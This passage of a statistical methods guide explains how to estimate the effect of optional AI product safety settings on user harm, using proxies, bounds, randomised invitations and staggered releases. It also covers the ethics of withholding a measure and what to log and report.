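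Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen apply the formula to the effect of smoking in pregnancy on birthweight, using the father's smoking as Z and the child's body mass index at age seven as W. The proxy estimate is a reduction of 136 grams. The true effect would be zero only if the mother's smoking lowered the child's later body mass index by about 1.5 kg/m². Researchers suspect that it raises the index, so a real effect on birthweight is more plausible.

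When the evidence doesn't support a single figure, the analyst can report a range. If the analyst in case 2 assumes only that the bias is at most 0.10 in either direction, the effect lies between −0.212 and −0.012. The password leaks suggest that adopters are more careful than non-adopters. If careful people also lose fewer files, the bias is negative, which narrows the range to between −0.112 and −0.012.

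*Identifiability and partial identification under spatial confounding in additive risk models* (2026) uses a similar method for disease rates in different neighbourhoods. The analyst can use a negative control outcome to rule out the part of the range where the bias has the wrong sign, and to check whether the bias it implies is compatible with the assumed limits. These ranges cover only uncertainty about confounding, so the analyst still has to widen them for sampling error.

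### Comparing adjustment, instruments and proxies

An instrument is a variable that affects uptake, is unrelated to the hidden trait, and affects the outcome only through uptake. The assumptions behind ordinary adjustment, instruments and proxies all tend to fail to some degree. Huang and McCartan ask which method these failures affect most.

In the linear model, an instrument's bias has two sources: its direct effect on the outcome, and the hidden trait's effect on the outcome multiplied by the trait's relationship with the instrument. Both are divided by the instrument's strength, so a weak instrument magnifies small errors. Proxies don't require Z to be unrelated to the hidden trait, but they add the requirements on W. If an instrument is related to the hidden trait, or W is flawed, the bias grows with the severity of hidden confounding, as it does with ordinary adjustment.

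Huang and McCartan calculate a robustness value for each method, which is the smallest violation of the method's assumptions that could account for its entire estimate. They measure a violation by how much variation is explained by a relationship that the method assumes is absent. In the data on surveillance and protest in Poland, the value was 0.331 for ordinary adjustment, 0.0173 for the instrument and 0.011 for the proxies. A hidden confounder that explained less than 33% of the remaining variation in both surveillance and protest could not reduce the ordinary estimate to zero. Violations of just over 1% could reduce the proxy estimate to zero.

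They also calculated how large the violations would be if the hidden confounder resembled one of the recorded variables. For ordinary adjustment, the robustness value was about seven times the largest of these violations. For instruments and proxies, it was between a ninth and a fifth of the size of the violations.

These figures do not show that the ordinary estimate is closest to the truth. In case 2, it is wrong by 7.2 points, while the proxy estimate is exactly right. The scale can also mislead when the outcome is a yes-or-no harm, because a violation of 1% may be quite large in practical terms. In case 2, caution cuts the risk of loss from 20% to 8% but explains only about 2% of the variation in losses among users with the same setting.

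Comparing the estimates also helps because accepting one has implications for the others. If the Polish proxies are valid, the ordinary estimate must be badly confounded. The hidden confounder's relationship with surveillance would have to be at least 11 times as strong as that of any recorded variable, or 15 times if the instrument is valid. An analyst who finds this implausible should doubt the proxies. In case 2, the analyst should likewise ask whether caution could account for the 7.2-point difference between the raw gap and the proxy estimate.

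### Choosing a method

The analyst can follow five steps to choose between a prognostic score, proxies, a range and an experiment. The company should first make sure that it detects harm equally well with and without the measure.

1. Decide how large an effect would change what the company does. For example, it might make the confirmation setting the default if the setting prevents at least one loss per 100 users, an effect of −0.01 or stronger.
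2. List the reasons people have for turning the measure on, and mark those that also affect the harm. If the logs record all the marked reasons and comparable users exist in both groups, use a prognostic score, preferably together with a propensity score.
3. If the logs leave out a marked reason, look for an uptake-side and an outcome-side proxy that reflect it. Use them if both survive the likely objections, Z predicts W strongly, and enough users came to harm. Report the ordinary estimate alongside.
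4. If no pair of proxies is convincing, or the estimate fails a test without a good explanation, set limits on the possible bias and report a range.
5. If the range includes effects that would lead to different decisions, or nobody can defend any limits, run an experiment.

In case 2, ignoring sampling error, the range of −0.112 to −0.012 justifies making the setting the default under the rule in step 1. If the prompts were so annoying that the company required an effect of −0.05 or lower, the same range would not be enough to decide.

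Parental controls suit neither prognostic scores nor proxies, so the procedure quickly leads to a randomised experiment. Because the bias could go in either direction, any defensible range for the effect will probably include zero.

A company can run an experiment without trying the other methods first. Gordon and colleagues argue that experiments are often cheaper for advertising platforms than storing all the data that adjustment would need. The same may be true of a software setting that the company can switch on remotely.

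### Randomised invitations

Even if users must remain free to choose, the company can randomise who is invited to turn the setting on. Suppose it shows a banner about the confirmation setting to a random half of eligible users, and 65% of those who see the banner have the setting on, compared with 50% of those who don't. If the setting lowers the risk of loss by four percentage points, the banner changes the average risk per invited user by 0.15 × −0.04 = −0.006.

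The analyst compares everyone in the invited group with everyone in the other group, whether or not they turned the setting on. Comparing only those who did would bring the selection bias back. Dividing the difference in losses by the difference in uptake gives the effect of the setting:

−0.006 / 0.15 = −0.040.

This calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The company chooses the invited users at random.
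- The invitation raises uptake.
- The invitation affects losses only by changing uptake.
- The invitation doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used the setting.

The company controls the assignment and can measure uptake, but the third assumption can easily fail. A banner that warns about lost files may lead people to make backups. If that lowers the invited group's loss rate by another 0.2 percentage points, the estimate becomes −0.008 / 0.15 = −0.053. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) confirms in simulations that larger samples do not remove this kind of bias. To reduce it, the company can show the other group a banner with the same warning but no mention of the setting.

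The result is the average effect on people who use the setting because of the invitation, here 15% of users. It does not measure the effect on the 50% who would have used it anyway or the 35% who declined. If the setting lowers losses by eight points for the persuaded users and four points for everyone else, the experiment will give −0.080. A company that wants to make a measure compulsory should be careful about relying on this result, because the people whose settings would change are those who declined the invitation.

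Invitations also require many users. The number in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result is approximately

n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the loss rate in the comparison group and d is the difference in loss rates. With p = 0.12 and d = 0.006, this is about 46,000 users per group. If every loss rate were a hundred times lower, it would be over five million.

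Sometimes a company has already sent invitations without randomising them, for instance by emailing its most active users. *The Emergency-Care Consequences of Disrupted Prevention* (2025) uses negative controls to test such an instrument. If the invitation predicts an outcome that neither it nor the measure could affect, it was not as good as random or it had an effect of its own. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that an invitation related to the hidden trait can still serve as Z if it doesn't affect the outcome directly and the analyst has a valid W. In their linear model, the estimate is correct if either the invitation was as good as random or the bridge function has the right form.

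### Staggered release

Companies rarely release a feature to everyone on the same day. If they choose the release order at random, users who are still waiting form a comparison group, and everyone eventually gets the measure. For an optional setting, access works like a very strong invitation, because nobody can use the setting before they have access.

Suppose the confirmation setting doesn't exist yet, so the average loss rate across all users in case 2 is 14%. The company gives a random group of users access to the setting, and half of the group turn it on.

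| Design | Difference in uptake | Difference in loss rate | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting switched on or off at random | 100 points | −0.040 | 1,200 |
| Access at random, half turn it on | 50 points | −0.020 | 4,700 |
| Invitation after launch | 15 points | −0.006 | 46,000 |

Randomising who gets access at launch needs about a tenth as many users as randomising who gets an invitation after launch. It also gives the effect on adopters, since nobody can use the measure without access. Launch is therefore the best time to learn what an optional measure does, before everyone has access.

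A staggered release needs large enough groups and a waiting period that covers the whole follow-up. People who share a repository, or teenagers in one family, should get access at the same time. Volunteers for early access can't be the first group, because they selected themselves.

Ghose Chowdhury simulated panels in which groups started treatment at different times and the effects differed between groups. A standard regression slightly understated the effect, partly because it compared newly treated users with users who already had the treatment. Methods that compare each new group only with users still waiting for treatment avoid this.

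Departures were a bigger problem in some simulations. When 30% of the data went missing for unrelated reasons, the estimate remained unbiased, but studies of a few hundred to a thousand users became 8 to 11 percentage points less likely to detect the effect. When treated users were more likely to leave after a bad outcome, the estimate was too small.

### Whether withholding a measure is acceptable

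The case for withholding a measure from some users is that nobody knows yet whether it works. Confirmation prompts might teach people to approve everything without reading it, and linking a teenager's account to a parent's might lead the teenager to use another chatbot that the parent can't see. If the company releases such a measure to everyone at once, it exposes every user to these risks and may never learn whether the measure works.

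Randomising is hardest to justify when the harm is severe and irreversible and there is already good evidence that the measure prevents it. After Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, for example, it would be hard to defend denying auto mode to people who want it. Consent is another objection, particularly for teenagers, who may not know that they are in an experiment and can't easily judge the risk.

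The company can avoid much of this conflict by randomising in ways that don't permanently deny anyone the measure. An invitation experiment leaves the setting available to everyone and randomises only who sees a banner inviting them to use it. A staggered release delays access for some users by a few weeks, which is easier to defend if the company couldn't have served everyone immediately. The company can also compare two versions of a measure, such as alerts to parents with and without advice on what to do next, so that nobody goes unprotected.

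For serious harms, people outside the product team should review the plan and set a rule for stopping early. Users who ask for the measure or show signs of immediate danger should get it, whichever group they are in. The analyst would exclude them from the analysis only if they asked or showed those signs before assignment, because later exclusions would make the groups different again.

### What to log and what to report

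Some of the necessary data can't be recovered later, so the company should start recording them before launch:

- every change to the setting, with its time and whether the user, a parent or the company made it
- who was eligible, who saw an invitation, and each user's probability of seeing it
- the recorded predictors of harm and candidate proxies as they stood before launch
- the version of the model and of any classifier that detects harm
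- how many sessions the company examined for harm in each group, with human labels for a random sample
- when people stopped using the product

A short optional question about why someone is turning the setting on would also help. The analyst can't adjust for the answers, because users who leave the setting off don't give any, but can use them to find reasons for uptake that the logs don't record. All these records are sensitive, so the company should decide in advance how long to keep them and who can see them.

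Analysts who publish an estimate should report the raw rates and the number of harmed users in each group, so readers can see how much of the result comes from adjustment. They should also state which users the estimated effect applies to, when follow-up started, and how many people they excluded for lack of overlap. If they used a prognostic score, they should report which users they fitted it on and how well it predicted harm among other non-adopters. If they used proxies, they should name the supposed hidden trait, explain why each field has its role, and report how strongly Z and W are associated.

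The report should list every test and proxy pair the analyst tried, including those with unwelcome results, and say which the analyst planned before seeing the outcomes. For negative controls, Bots and colleagues also ask analysts to report the kind of bias each one is meant to detect, the result that would count as null, and whether the test had enough data to find a problem. A table like the one for the raw gap, including how strong a hidden trait would have to be to overturn the conclusion, lets readers who know the product better than the analyst judge for themselves.
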